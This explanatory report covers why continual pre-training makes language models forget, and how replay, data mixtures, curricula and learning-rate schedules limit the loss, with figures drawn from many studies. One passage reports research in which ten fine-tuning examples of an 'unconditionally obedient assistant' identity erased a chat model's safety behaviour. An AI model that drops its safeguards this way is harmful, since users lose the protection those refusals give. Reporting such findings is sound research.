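# Why continual pre-training makes language models forget, and how replay, data mixtures and curricula limit the loss

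## What continual pre-training is and how forgetting is measured

Continual pre-training means training an existing language model further on a large new body of text, with the same objective as in its original training. Companies and research groups use it to teach a model a new language, a field such as law or mathematics, or events more recent than its original training data. The model usually learns the new material but loses some of its earlier abilities, a loss called forgetting. Much of the research on continual pre-training concerns how to limit forgetting, and many of the remedies change which text the model trains on.

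### Training by next-token prediction

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers inside it, so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. The usual measure of error is the cross-entropy loss. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Models*, a survey of continual learning for language models, write it for a passage of T tokens as

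L = −(1/T) · Σₜ log P(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁)

Here wₜ is the token at position t, and the sum runs over all positions. A loss of 2.0 (with natural logarithms) means that the model gave the correct tokens a geometric mean probability of about 13.5%. Perplexity is e raised to the loss, here about 7.4, as if the model were choosing among 7.4 equally likely tokens at each position. A rise of 0.1 in loss raises perplexity by about 10.5%, whatever the starting loss.

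At each training step, the computer takes a batch of text, works out which direction each parameter should move to lower the loss, and moves it a little. The learning rate controls the size of the move, and it normally changes over a run. In the experiments in *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* (Ibrahim, Thérien and colleagues, 2024), it climbs to its peak over the first 1% of steps and then falls along a cosine curve to a tenth of the peak. Because training ends at a low learning rate, whoever resumes it has to decide whether to raise the rate again (called re-warming).

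A run's token budget is the number of tokens it trains on, counting repeats. In *Replay on Demand*, Thede, Chen and colleagues (2026) adapted models to legal and to German text with batches of 1,024 sequences of 4,096 tokens each, or about 4.2 million tokens per step. Just under 3,000 steps gave a budget of about 12 billion tokens.

Pre-training is the first long training run, which starts from random parameters and uses text such as web pages, books and code. It produces a base model, which can continue a text but has little ability to follow instructions. Fine-tuning usually comes afterwards and uses much smaller sets of examples, typically instructions paired with good answers, with the loss computed on the answer. Continual pre-training falls between the two. It uses raw text and next-token prediction, as pre-training does, but starts from a trained model.

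Researchers use the terms "continual pre-training" and "finetuning" inconsistently. Ibrahim and colleagues reserve "continual pre-training" for new datasets of at least 100 billion tokens, while Thede and colleagues apply it to a dataset of 12 billion. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) use "finetuning" for next-token training on only 10 million tokens of mathematical text. The training objective and the number of tokens are therefore safer guides than the name.

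### Why organisations continue instead of starting again

The main reason to continue training an existing model rather than start over is that it takes less compute. Ibrahim and colleagues worked with 300 billion tokens of the Pile, an English text collection from 2020, and about as much of SlimPajama, a newer one. Training a new model on both takes 600 billion tokens, while continuing from a model already trained on the Pile takes only 300 billion more. If a third collection of the same size were added, starting over would take 900 billion tokens and continuing would still take 300 billion.

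Models are also updated often because they become outdated. *TiC-LM* (Li, Armandpour and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier findings that performance declines as the time gap between training text and test text widens. Its benchmark for repeated updating uses 114 monthly web crawls, with up to 2.9 trillion tokens in total.

Many developers who continue pre-training an existing model could not retrain it from scratch even if they had the money, because the publishers of most open models release the parameters but not the training text. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, built its programming model Composer 2 on an open base model, Kimi K2.5. Rush explains in *A technical report on Composer 2* that Cursor first continued pre-training on a mix weighted towards code, then applied reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful work. Continual pre-training can also adapt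 a model to a particular language. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026), a project on open models for Portuguese, reports substantial gains from a modest amount of extra training on a strong multilingual base.

How much a model could forget depends partly on the distribution shift, which is how much the new training text differs from the old. Ibrahim and colleagues studied a weak shift, from the Pile to SlimPajama, and a strong one, from the Pile to German web pages. The first is weak because both datasets are in English and draw on many of the same kinds of source.

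### Forgetting before language models

Researchers observed the problem in networks far too small to handle language. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999), a review of the first decade of work, describes the experiment that made it famous. In 1989, Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a network on the 17 single-digit sums that contain a one until it answered all of them correctly. Then they trained it on the sums that contain a two. Within one to five learning trials, accuracy on the ones fell from 100% to 20%. Five trials later it was 1%, and by 15 trials the network answered none of the first set correctly. People also forget a first list of word pairs when they learn a second, but they forget it gradually.

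Forgetting is part of a wider problem called the stability–plasticity dilemma. Mermillod, Bugaiska and Bonin (2013), in *The stability-plasticity dilemma*, describe it as a continuum with a failure at each end. A network with too much plasticity constantly overwrites old learning with new, while one with too much stability becomes fixed in what it learned first and barely learns new material.

Two early results in French's review are directly relevant to language models. The first is that rehearsal, which means mixing some of the old items in with the new ones, reduced forgetting in every version researchers tried. In 1995, Anthony Robins showed that it helps even when the old items are gone. He fed random inputs to the trained network, recorded its outputs, and mixed those input-output pairs in with the new items. The second result, from McRae and Hetherington in 1993, is that interference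 disappeared when a network had first trained on a random sample from a highly regular domain. Language is such a domain, and a base model is trained on an enormous sample of it.

That may be part of why forgetting in language models is usually a matter of degree. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) compared general Qwen2.5 models with versions specialised in code or mathematics through further pre-training. They found low to moderate forgetting across most kinds of knowledge, with clearly more in the mathematical models. The old collapse is still easy to reproduce in a small model, though. Marek and colleagues trained a language model of two million parameters on addition, digit reversal, sorting and modular addition in turn, and it lost all its accuracy on each earlier task. When they mixed in examples of the earlier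 tasks that the model itself had generated, the forgetting disappeared. They conclude that a model can learn without forgetting if the training objective includes a signal from the old data and the model has spare capacity.

### Replay, mixtures and curricula

Replay, the current name for rehearsal, means training on old text, or a substitute for it, alongside new text. Native replay uses data the base model was trained on. Proxy replay uses other public text that resembles that data, and self-generated replay uses the base model's own output, as in Robins's scheme. The simplest procedure interleaves a fixed proportion of old samples with the new ones. *Revisiting Replay and Gradient Alignment for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (Abbes, Subbaraj and colleagues, 2025) sets out this procedure as its basic algorithm. The replay share is the proportion of old samples, counted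 in tokens.

A data mixture is the full list of such proportions. When Ibrahim and colleagues trained on SlimPajama, about 52% of the samples came from the Common Crawl web archive, 27% from C4 (a filtered web collection), 5% from the code site GitHub, and the remaining 16% in roughly equal parts from scientific papers, books, Wikipedia and the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. Adding a 5% replay share reduces each of these figures by a twentieth, so Common Crawl drops from 52.1% to 49.5%, and the Pile enters the list at 5%. The replay share is only one number in the mixture and does not specify which text is replayed, so two runs with the same share can protect quite different abilities.

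The share also fixes how heavily old text counts. If a fraction r of the tokens is replay, training minimises in effect

L(new) + [r / (1 − r)] · L(old)

At a share of 5%, the old text has about one nineteenth of the weight of the new. At 50% the weights are equal.

A curriculum is a plan for changing the data as training proceeds. In most of the relevant cases, it changes the proportions of the data mixture over time, either on a preset schedule or through a program that adjusts them in response to measurements. A fixed replay share is the special case in which the proportions stay constant. Curricula can also set the order of individual texts. *When to Review* (Atreya, Batra and colleagues, 2026) does this with spaced repetition, the method behind flashcard programs, to select which old examples are due for review at each step.

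### Two measures of forgetting

The first measure is the rise in loss on held-out old text, meaning text of the old kind that nobody used for training. A single average over all of it is easy to compute and can mislead, because gains in one place cancel losses in another. Thede and colleagues therefore compare the new model with the base model source by source:

F = Σₒ wₒ · max(0, ℓ_new(o) − ℓ_base(o))

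Here ℓ is the loss on source o, and wₒ is that source's share of the old corpus. The cap at zero means that an improvement counts as no forgetting and never as negative forgetting. An invented example with three sources shows the difference:

| Source | Weight | Base loss | New loss | Change | Contribution to F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 0.5 | 2.50 | 2.40 | −0.10 | 0 |
| Books | 0.2 | 2.70 | 2.50 | −0.20 | 0 |
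| Code | 0.3 | 1.00 | 1.30 | +0.30 | 0.09 |

The model's perplexity on code rises from 2.7 to 3.7, but this forgetting doesn't appear in either average. The weighted average loss is 2.09 both before and after training, and the unweighted average of the changes is zero. The capped formula gives F = 0.09.

F can also miss some forgetting. An improvement on Python can hide forgetting of Fortran if both belong to the source "code", and a source with a weight of 0.01 can deteriorate badly while barely changing F. Thede and colleagues use an unweighted average over sources as a second check. Their no-replay run on German with Qwen3.5-9B, a nine-billion-parameter model, ended at F = 0.419. If loss rose by that much on every source, perplexity would increase by about half.

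The amount of forgetting measured also depends on the point of comparison. In this report, forgetting always means decline from the base model. Abbes and colleagues instead measure from the lowest loss the model reached on the old text, which gives a larger figure whenever that loss first improved and then worsened. Ibrahim and colleagues also compare their continued models with a model trained from scratch on old and new text together, to test whether continuing was a good substitute for starting again.

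The second measure is the fall in accuracy on tests of old abilities, such as general-knowledge questions or reasoning problems. This is closer to what users care about, but it is also an average, so gains on some questions can hide losses on others. A fall from 80% to 70% could mean that the model lost 10% of the answers, or that it lost 25% and gained 15%. As Harmon and colleagues put it, knowing one US president does not make up for forgetting another. They count the questions that a model answered correctly before training and wrongly after it separately from those that changed from wrong to right.

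Most of these tests are multiple choice, so some of the flips are lucky guesses that ran out of luck. If a model guesses evenly among k options whenever it does not know, and its guesses before and after training are independent, the share of questions that flip from right to wrong by chance is

(1 − accuracy before) / (k − 1) · (1 − accuracy after)

With four options and a fall from 80% to 70%, this comes to 0.20/3 × 0.30, or 2%. If 10% of the questions flipped from right to wrong, 8% remain as forgetting. (Harmon and colleagues give "about 6%" for this case, which does not follow from their own formula.)

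A model that answers a question wrongly may still have the knowledge. Harmon and colleagues saw code-trained models respond to a simple question about a president and then continue into program code, often with the answer somewhere in it. Including examples in the prompt partly fixed this. Scores on such tests are also noisy, so small differences are unreliable.

The two measures can give different results. In two of Thede and colleagues' German runs with Qwen3.5-9B, one with a fixed replay share and one with a changing curriculum, loss-based forgetting was 0.019. Average accuracy on old abilities, again counting a gain in any of four groups of tests as zero, fell by 3.9 points with the fixed share and 5.2 with the curriculum. These are single runs, and the replay was proxy text, so the gap may be partly chance. Still, a low F on another model's training text is weak evidence that the old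 abilities are intact.

### Matched token budgets

Replay takes up training time, so its measured benefit depends on whether the replayed tokens count toward the training budget. Ibrahim and colleagues count them, comparing models on a matched token budget. In their illustration, a model without replay trains on 100 billion new tokens, and a model with 5% replay trains on 95 billion new tokens and 5 billion old ones. Because replay displaces new text, the comparison includes any resulting harm to adaptation. If the second model had trained on all 100 billion new tokens plus 5 billion old ones, replay would have seemed to have no drawback, even though it required 5% more training.

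At high replay shares, the distinction can decide the result. If half of a 12-billion-token budget goes to replay, a model sees only 6 billion tokens of new text, and its adaptation may look poor only because training stopped early. Thede and colleagues checked this by letting their fixed-replay runs on German continue until they converged. Adaptation improved, but the runs needed up to 2.27 times the matched budget. They also trained a "max replay" model on all the old and new text they had, which took about twice the budget, so they left it out of the matched comparison. Much of that model's good retention may come from the extra training rather than the recipe.

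Two runs that train on the same number of tokens can also use different amounts of computation. Thede and colleagues' method runs the current model over twice as many sequences as it trains on, to pick the most useful half. The token count does not include this scoring.

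## Why training on new text damages old abilities

Training on new text changes a model's parameters to lower the loss on that text, without measuring how the change affects the loss on old text. The damage depends mostly on how far the parameters move and how sensitive the loss on old text is to changes along that path. A small or heavily trained model may also run out of capacity for new information.

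### The old loss after a change in the weights

Let θ stand for the base model's parameters, or weights, and d for the change that further training makes to them. As long as d is small, the loss on old text is approximately

L_old(θ + d) ≈ L_old(θ) + g · d + ½ dᵀHd

The gradient g lists the slope of the old loss with respect to each parameter, and g · d is how much the loss would change if those slopes stayed constant. The Hessian matrix H describes curvature, or how the slopes change as the parameters move.

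Pre-training spends its whole length moving the parameters downhill on this same loss, so little slope remains by the end. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, therefore drop the gradient term, which leaves

forgetting ≈ ½ dᵀHd = ½ · ‖d‖² · κ

Here ‖d‖ is the distance moved and κ is the curvature of the old loss in the direction of the move. Doubling the distance quadruples the damage. Direction can matter much more than distance, because curvature varies enormously between directions. Suppose the old loss has a curvature of 100 in one direction and 0.01 in another. A move of length 0.1 raises the loss by 0.5 in the first direction and by 0.00005 in the second.

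The gradient is zero only when averaged over all the old text. The gradients for web pages and for code can still be large if they cancel. A small change to the weights can then improve the model on web pages and harm it on code from the first step, while the average loss hardly changes. This may partly explain why Thede and colleagues found that training a 12-billion-parameter model on German damaged some categories of old knowledge far more than others.

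Watts and colleagues also checked the formula against real training runs. They fine-tuned 60-million-parameter models on program code, computed ½ dᵀHd for the actual change in weights, and compared it with the measured rise in loss on old text. The formula usually overestimated the damage. It was close when the fine-tuning learning rate was low or pre-training had been short, and became less accurate as either increased. For continual pre-training on billions of tokens, the formula is more useful for identifying which factors affect forgetting than for predicting how much will occur.

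### Why the updates reach sensitive directions

Only a tiny fraction of directions have high curvature, so a random change of the weights would mostly miss them, but training on a new task does not. In *On the Implicit Adversariality of Catastrophic Forgetting in Deep Continual Learning*, Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained networks on one task and then another, and measured how the second round of training moved the weights. Nearly 10% of the movement (by squared length) fell within the 0.06% of directions in which the old task's loss curved most. This multiplied the forgetting by a factor on the order of 1,000, while random changes of the same size did almost no harm. The pattern appeared even when the old task was classifying images and the new one was judging the sentiment of sentences.

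They attribute this to both tasks passing through the same weight matrices. Training on the old task leaves these matrices with a few dominant directions, which determine both which weight changes affect the old loss most and where the new task's gradients point. They prove a version of this for simplified networks without nonlinear steps. Their measurements support dropping the gradient term, which accounted for little of the forgetting and sometimes predicted an improvement. The curvature term tracked the early rise in the old loss well. The experiments used small image and text networks, so the factor of 1,000 may not carry over to a large language model.

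### Conflicting gradients

One plain training step on new text changes the weights by −η · g_new, where η is the learning rate. To first order, the old loss then changes by

−η (g_old · g_new)

If the dot product in brackets is positive, learning the new text also helps with the old. *Revisiting Replay and Gradient Alignment for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* calls this transfer. If the dot product is negative, the step causes interference.

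At the start of continual pre-training, g_old is close to zero, so there is little of either. Training then creates the conflict. Once the weights have moved by d, the slope of the old loss is about Hd. Suppose, to keep things simple, that the new text's gradient stays the same for k steps, so that d = −kη · g_new. Then

g_old · g_new ≈ −kη · (g_newᵀ H g_new)

The right-hand side is negative whenever the old loss curves upwards in the direction of the new gradient, and its size grows with every step. The harm per step therefore increases steadily, and the total harm grows with the square of the number of steps, until the new gradient shrinks or changes direction. Replay adds the old text's gradient to the update, which pulls the weights back as soon as the old loss begins to slope upwards.

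Most real training runs don't apply the plain gradient but use Adam, an optimiser that adds momentum (a running average of recent gradients) and rescales the update for each parameter. In *A Step Towards Forgetting*, Ruscio, Nabarro and Thompson (2026) separated the effect of momentum from that of the current gradient while small language models learned a second classification task. In all 13 runs that they analysed this way, momentum lowered the total probability of the old task's answers, while the current gradient on its own raised it. The harm came mostly from the older gradients in the average, which the optimiser had computed at earlier values of the weights. An update can therefore do damage even when the dot product between current gradients indicates no harm.

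### Why a stronger shift does more harm

If the new text came from the same distribution as the old, its gradient would also average nearly zero, and the weights would barely move. The more the new text differs, the larger its gradient is at the start of training, and the further the weights usually have to move to reach a low loss on it.

Han, Song and Park (2026), in *A Deafening Silence*, trained several base models on 40 million tokens of mathematics, code or Korean, without replay. They report forgetting as the average rise in loss on the other kinds of text:

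| Base model | Mathematics | Code | Korean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 410 million parameters | 0.043 | 0.080 | 0.657 |
| Pythia, 1.4 billion | 0.056 | 0.083 | 0.512 |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 0.026 | 0.181 | 0.626 |

Training on Korean did 3.5 to 8 times as much damage as training on code. The comparison is slightly inexact because each run used its own best learning rate and the test text excluded whatever the model was being trained on.

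Han and colleagues traced a good part of this damage to specific weights. A language model has an output vector for every token, which it compares with the context to score that token as the next one. Each training step raises the score of the correct token and lowers the scores of all the others. If a common English word never occurs in the Korean text, every step lowers its score. The gradients on its vector are tiny, because the model already considers the word unlikely in a Korean sentence, but they all point the same way, and Adam scales small, consistent gradients up to nearly full-sized steps. The vectors of absent tokens therefore drift throughout training. When Han and colleagues froze the output weights with the smallest gradients, forgetting fell by 31% to 51% in five of six settings, and the models learned Korean as well as before. These weights hardly affect the loss on Korean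 but strongly affect the loss on English.

This suggests a check that takes little computation and can be done before training, which is to count how many tokens of the old text are rare in the new text. For the Pythia models, tokens that occurred fewer than 1,000 times in the new text made up 34% of the old text when the new text was mathematics, 56% when it was code and 63% when it was Korean. Ranking the three datasets by this share gave the correct order of forgetting for every model in the table. The share is a poor guide to the amount of forgetting, because it was only seven percentage points higher for Korean than for code, while forgetting was at least six times as great.

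### Limited capacity

The damage described so far depends on how training updates the weights, and updating them differently might avoid it. But a model with a finite number of parameters can store only a finite amount of information. Once it is full, it can learn something new only by losing something it has stored, however its weights are updated.

Marek and colleagues tested this with English and Spanish web text. They first trained models of six million parameters from scratch on various mixes of the two languages until the loss stopped improving. No mix gave a low loss on both languages. The order of training can't explain this result, because the models saw both from the beginning.

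They then trained two pre-trained models further on Spanish. One had been pre-trained on 20 tokens per parameter, close to the ratio that gives the best performance for a given amount of compute, and the other on 17,000. To protect English, the training objective penalised any change in the model's predictions on replay text it had generated itself. The lightly trained model improved at Spanish and kept its English, but the heavily trained one could gain Spanish only by losing English. Strengthening the penalty changed only how much Spanish it gained and how much English it lost.

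A wider set of runs showed the same pattern. Every model reached the target loss on Spanish when the penalty was weak, but forgetting was severe. A strong penalty reduced forgetting, but the small and heavily trained models then failed to reach the target within 100 passes over the data. Marek and colleagues also found that, among models pre-trained to the same loss, larger ones forgot less. A larger model needs fewer tokens to reach a given loss, so the larger models had more parameters and less training to store.

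In runs that moved from educational web pages to mathematics, replay reduced forgetting more than increasing model size did. Larger models forgot less even without replay, but a strong replay penalty on old text removed most of the forgetting at every size, which no increase in size achieved. Larger models kept some advantage even with the penalty. Replay can preserve what a model knows while the model has spare capacity, but it doesn't increase that capacity.

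A rival explanation for why heavily trained models forget more is that their loss on old text curves more sharply as fine-tuning changes the weights. Watts and colleagues pre-trained models of 60 million parameters on up to 192 billion tokens, or 3,200 per parameter, and found that this curvature increased as pre-training went on. They also pre-trained the models with sharpness-aware minimisation, which lowers the loss at nearby weights as well as the current ones. After fine-tuning on code to the same level, these models' loss on old text had risen by 0.1, compared with 0.5 after ordinary pre-training. They still forgot less when compared with ordinary models that had the same loss before fine-tuning. Two models of the same size with the same loss on old text presumably hold similar amounts of information, so capacity alone can't explain the difference.

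The same thing happened in OLMo-2-1B, a larger open model with about a billion parameters that had already trained on 4 trillion tokens. Watts and colleagues trained it on 50 billion more, using either the standard optimiser or sharpness-aware minimisation, and then fine-tuned both versions on mathematical problems. The sharpness-aware version forgot 31% less, although it had no advantage on text about music. At least some of the forgetting in a heavily trained model therefore comes from a sharply curved loss, and better training can avoid it. The from-scratch experiment with English and Spanish is still good evidence that a hard limit exists, at least for a very small model.

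### Is an eight-billion-parameter model full?

Take a model with eight billion parameters that has trained on 15 trillion tokens. It has seen 1,875 tokens per parameter, which is 94 times the ratio of Marek and colleagues' lightly trained model and a ninth of the ratio of their heavily trained one. They cite earlier estimates that a language model can store 2 to 4 bits per parameter. For eight billion parameters, this comes to

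8 billion × 2 to 4 bits = 16 to 32 billion bits

or 2 to 4 gigabytes. Spread over 15 trillion tokens, that is only 0.001 to 0.002 bits per token.

The number of tokens a model was trained on is a poor guide to how much information it has kept, so it doesn't show that this model is full. Random tokens from a vocabulary of 130,000 carry about 17 bits each, so one or two billion of them would fill the model. Real text carries much less information per token because it is highly repetitive, and a model retains only some of that information. If this model kept an average of 0.0005 bits per token, it would be less than half full, while at 0.002 it would be at or near its limit. Marek and colleagues used model size and pre-training loss as stand-ins for stored information, which they didn't measure.

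The ratio of tokens to parameters isn't enough to show how much free space a large model has left, either. Their heavily trained model was more than 1,000 times smaller, and most of their other experiments used models of at most 46 million parameters. The trillionth token of web text probably adds less new information than the billionth, so the same ratio could leave a large model with more free space than a small one. Whether that space is enough also depends on the new text, since a year of news presumably needs less room than a new language.

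A more direct test would be to train the model on new text with strong replay for a long time. If the loss on new text levelled off well above the loss the model reaches without replay, that would point to a lack of capacity, although slow optimisation could look similar.

### Lost knowledge and lost access

A model may fail a test on information it still stores. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, named this problem "spurious forgetting" and devised a way to detect it. They trained a model on statements about 100,000 invented people, then on questions and answers about them, and finally on questions and answers about 20,000 new people. Within the first 150 steps of the last stage, accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%. During those steps, the gradients for the old and new questions pointed in opposite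 directions.

To find out whether the facts were gone, they took copies of the model saved throughout training, fine-tuned each one briefly on half of the old questions, and tested it on the other half. Fine-tuning on one person's birthday can't teach a model anyone else's, so a high score had to come from facts that were still in the weights. The copies from the first 150 steps scored nearly 100%. The copy from the end of training still scored 96%, compared with only about 20% without the brief fine-tuning.

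The same can happen to behaviour in a full-sized model. Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on ten examples that gave it the identity of an unconditionally obedient assistant, and its score on a safety test fell from 100% to 0%. Ten examples of refusals, far too few to teach safe behaviour from nothing, brought the score back to about 99%.

Ruscio and colleagues told the two kinds of loss apart without retraining. If S is the set of possible answers to an old question and y is the correct one, then

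−log p(y) = −log p(y | S) − log p(S)

The first term on the right rises when the model confuses the old answers with one another, and the second rises when probability shifts to tokens outside the set. For example, a model might give 95% of its probability to the old answers, and 80% of that to the correct one. After training on a new task, it gives the old answers only 10%, but 85% of that goes to the correct one. Its loss rises from 0.27 to 2.47, even though it has become slightly better at choosing among the old answers.

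Ruscio and colleagues observed something close to this when they trained three small models to classify the sentiment of sentences and then the topics of news articles. In all 18 runs, probability leaked from the old answers to other tokens, while confusion among the old answers decreased in 16. In three runs with Pythia-410M, accuracy on the old task fell to zero because some other token was always more probable. When the researchers allowed only the old answers, accuracy was 63%, 78% and 81%. Guessing between two answers gives 50%, so the run at 63% showed little usable knowledge. A multiple-choice test that compares only the listed options can't detect leakage. When the model writes freely, leakage and ignorance both produce wrong answers, so accuracy alone doesn't distinguish them.

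Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, found that a model can regain access to old facts without any replay. They taught a small model facts about two groups of invented people, drawing each group's answers from a separate half of the possible answers. Then they trained it on new people whose answers all came from the second group's half. Recall of the first group collapsed before the model had learned the new facts, partly recovered as the model learned them, and later declined slowly.

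Palit and colleagues attribute the collapse to a shift that the new facts share. Early in training, all the new facts push the model towards the same half of the answers, which shifts its internal state in the same direction for old questions too. The old facts keep their positions relative to one another, but the new answers score higher than the old ones. Once the model has learned the new facts individually, the shared shift makes them harder to tell apart, so training reverses it. When the researchers subtracted the average shift from the scores for the first group's answers, the collapse disappeared and only the slow decline remained. That decline comes from changes specific to each fact, which training on the new facts does not undo.

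Palit and colleagues also trained OLMo 2 1B on new facts and tracked its recall of general facts it already knew. When the new facts were random details about invented people, recall of the old facts dropped and then recovered. When the new facts were about real products and their manufacturers, recall never recovered. The kind of product helps predict the manufacturer, so the shared shift stays useful and training does not reverse it. Yet the model still stored most of the old facts. They came back when the researchers removed the single strongest direction from the change in each weight matrix, while removing a random direction of the same size had no effect.

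Ordinary text is full of regularities like the one between products and manufacturers, so a developer shouldn't count on lost access returning by itself. Continual pre-training also lasts much longer than these experiments, which gives the slow kind of forgetting more time to build up. It is unknown how much of the loss after billions of tokens is only lost access, but researchers could estimate it with Zheng and colleagues' recovery test.

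### Do larger models forget less?

Studies disagree on how much model size affects forgetting, largely because they hold different things constant. Harmon and colleagues found that larger models forgot slightly less after continual pre-training on a specialist field. Marek and colleagues found an advantage for larger models when they took models with equal loss before the new training and compared them at the point where they reached equal loss on the new text.

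By contrast, *Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2025) reports that when models were fine-tuned on a series of language tasks, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B learned more than smaller models but often forgot more as well. Phi-3.5-mini, with about half as many parameters, forgot very little. However, these models also differ in developer and training data, and Orca-2-7b, which is as large as the Qwen model, learned well and forgot little, so size can't be the whole explanation. How much a model learns matters too, since a model that changes less on the new tasks has less opportunity to forget. Some of the measured forgetting may also be lost access, as in the experiments of Zheng and colleagues.

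Han and colleagues trained models of different sizes, all from the Pythia family, on 40 million tokens of Korean each. Forgetting fell from 0.66 at 410 million parameters to 0.47 at 1.4 billion, 0.11 at 6.9 billion and 0.10 at 12 billion. But because the token budget was fixed, the largest model received only a twenty-ninth as much Korean per parameter as the smallest of these four. In longer runs, forgetting in the two largest models kept growing between 40 and 160 million tokens, from 0.24 to 0.31 in the 6.9-billion-parameter model and from 0.04 to 0.08 in the 12-billion-parameter one. All Pythia models also had the same amount of pre-training, about 300 billion tokens, which is over 700 per parameter for the 410-million-parameter model and 25 for the largest. The larger models therefore had more spare capacity as well as less new text for their size.

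The evidence favours larger models when pre-training loss and learning on the new text are equal. It doesn't show that size makes an eight-billion-parameter model safe, especially after 15 trillion tokens of pre-training. Abbes and colleagues offer a more practical comparison for developers who can choose a model's size. They trained models of 99 million to 6 billion parameters on English, French and German in turn to test whether extra compute was better used for replay or for more parameters. A replay share of 25% was a better use of compute than a larger model without replay, but increasing the model's size was a better use than raising the share from 25% to 50%.

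## The early drop in performance when training resumes

A model's old abilities often decline fastest at the start of continual pre-training, and some of the decline later reverses. Part of this early drop comes from raising the learning rate, which lowers performance even when the training data stays the same, and the rest comes from the change in data.

### Why the learning rate has to rise again

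Developers end pre-training at a low learning rate because this lowers the loss. Each batch is a small sample of the text, so its gradient points only roughly in the right direction, and the weights jitter around good values. In a simplified model with one parameter and plain gradient steps, the jitter adds about ησ²/4 to the loss, where η is the learning rate and σ² is the variance of the noise in the gradient, so cutting the learning rate by 90% removes about 90% of this excess.

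A low learning rate slows learning. *K2-V2* (2025), the technical report on an open language model, describes an extreme case. Once the rate fell below 0.0000015, the overall size of the weights stopped changing, and the developers suspected that learning had stalled. They ended pre-training at a higher rate because they planned further stages of training.

Ibrahim and colleagues tested how to resume training after a model's learning rate has finished decaying. They used a 405-million-parameter model whose rate had fallen from 0.0003 to 0.00003 over 300 billion tokens of the Pile. They continued training it on SlimPajama or German text, either holding the rate at one of those two values or raising it to a new peak (re-warming) and lowering it again (re-decaying). Re-warming followed by re-decaying gave clearly the best adaptation on both datasets. Holding the rate at 0.00003 caused the least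 forgetting but also the weakest adaptation to German. Among peaks of 0.00015, 0.0003 and 0.0006, higher peaks slightly increased both adaptation and forgetting. The length of the warm-up hardly mattered after 50 billion tokens, although jumping straight to the peak caused a brief spike in the loss.

To find out how much of the forgetting came from the rate itself, they also re-warmed the model while it continued on the Pile, the text it already knew. The table shows the largest rise in loss on held-out Pile text:

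| Peak learning rate | Continuing on the Pile | Continuing on SlimPajama |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0003 | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| 0.0006 | 0.20 | 0.45 |

Doubling the peak learning rate doubled the rise in loss on familiar text, as the jitter formula predicts, while changing the dataset added about 0.25 at either rate. The rise caused by jitter should disappear once the learning rate comes down again. In the SlimPajama run with a peak rate of 0.0003, the loss on the Pile ended 0.27 above its starting value, about three quarters of its largest rise.

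A lower peak learning rate is therefore one way to limit forgetting, but it lengthens training. Marek and colleagues trained models of six million parameters on English and then on Spanish until they reached a fixed loss, using a range of learning rates. Lower rates on Spanish caused less forgetting, but below a certain rate, halving it doubled the number of steps without reducing forgetting further. When each batch mixed Spanish with replay, the models could train at a high rate and reach the target much sooner, without the forgetting that such a rate otherwise causes. These models were tiny, but Ibrahim and colleagues also used replay when re-warming models of up to 10 billion parameters to the full pre-training rate, and forgetting stayed low when the distribution shift was weak.

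Replay may also make the first few training steps less disruptive. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) reports a large spike in training loss at the start of fine-tuning. Higher learning rates made the spike larger but still led to a lower final loss. The paper suggests that replay helps by making the change of data less abrupt or by giving the model more steps to recover, but it tests neither explanation.

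### Schedules without a fixed end

A cosine schedule needs a planned end point. If training resumes after that point, the result is worse than if one schedule had covered the whole length from the start, according to *Training Dynamics of the Cooldown Stage in Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rate Scheduler* (2025). Ibrahim and colleagues therefore tried "infinite" schedules, which avoid re-warming. The rate rises once, falls to a moderate constant value and stays there for as long as new data keep arriving. Whenever the developer needs a finished model, a short final phase lowers the rate from η_const to η_min:

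η = η_const · (η_min / η_const)^p

Here p runs from 0 to 1 over the final phase. The developer releases the finished model but resumes later training from a copy saved just before this phase.

On 300 billion tokens of SlimPajama, these schedules reached about the same final loss as a cosine schedule. Ibrahim and colleagues then split the data into three parts of 100 billion tokens each and trained on them in turn. The loss jumped at each boundary because they had reset the optimiser, but it recovered immediately, and forgetting was negligible. All three parts came from the same distribution, so this showed only that the schedule itself does little harm.

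*Beyond Cosine Decay* (2025) ran the missing test by training a model of 570 million parameters on 100 billion tokens each of English web text, program code and German in turn. The model retained more with the infinite schedule than with repeated cosine schedules, and scored better on standard language tests. In *Learning Dynamics in Continual Pre-Training for Large Language Models*, Wang, Tissue and colleagues (2025) found that models that had ended pre-training at a higher learning rate reached a lower loss on the new text. They advise developers of open models to release such a version alongside the finished one.

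Ibrahim and colleagues report that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, continued training its DeepSeek-V2 model from a checkpoint whose learning rate had not yet decayed. They say this training, on 6 trillion tokens with 30% replay, greatly improved the model's programming while keeping most of its general language ability. Outsiders who start from a fully decayed open model don't have this option and need to re-warm the learning rate.

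### Test scores that fall before they rise

Continual learning researchers used to test a network on old tasks only after it had finished learning a new one. *Continual evaluation for lifelong learning* (2022) tested image classifiers throughout training and found that accuracy on old tasks dropped sharply at each switch to a new task and then recovered, a pattern it named the stability gap.

Guo, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Continual Pre-training by Mitigating the Stability Gap*, found a similar curve in language models. They trained OpenLlama-3B, an open model with three billion parameters, on 50 billion tokens of medical text. They selected the text by fitting a simple word-sequence model to Wikipedia articles on medical terms and keeping the web pages that were most predictable under that model. The average score on four medical tests fell over the first 5 billion tokens,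 then recovered and passed its starting value. Meanwhile, perplexity on the medical Wikipedia articles fell steadily. The conference version, *Efficient Domain Continual pretraining by Mitigating the Stability Gap* (2025), adds averages over five runs and a statistical test that confirms the drop.

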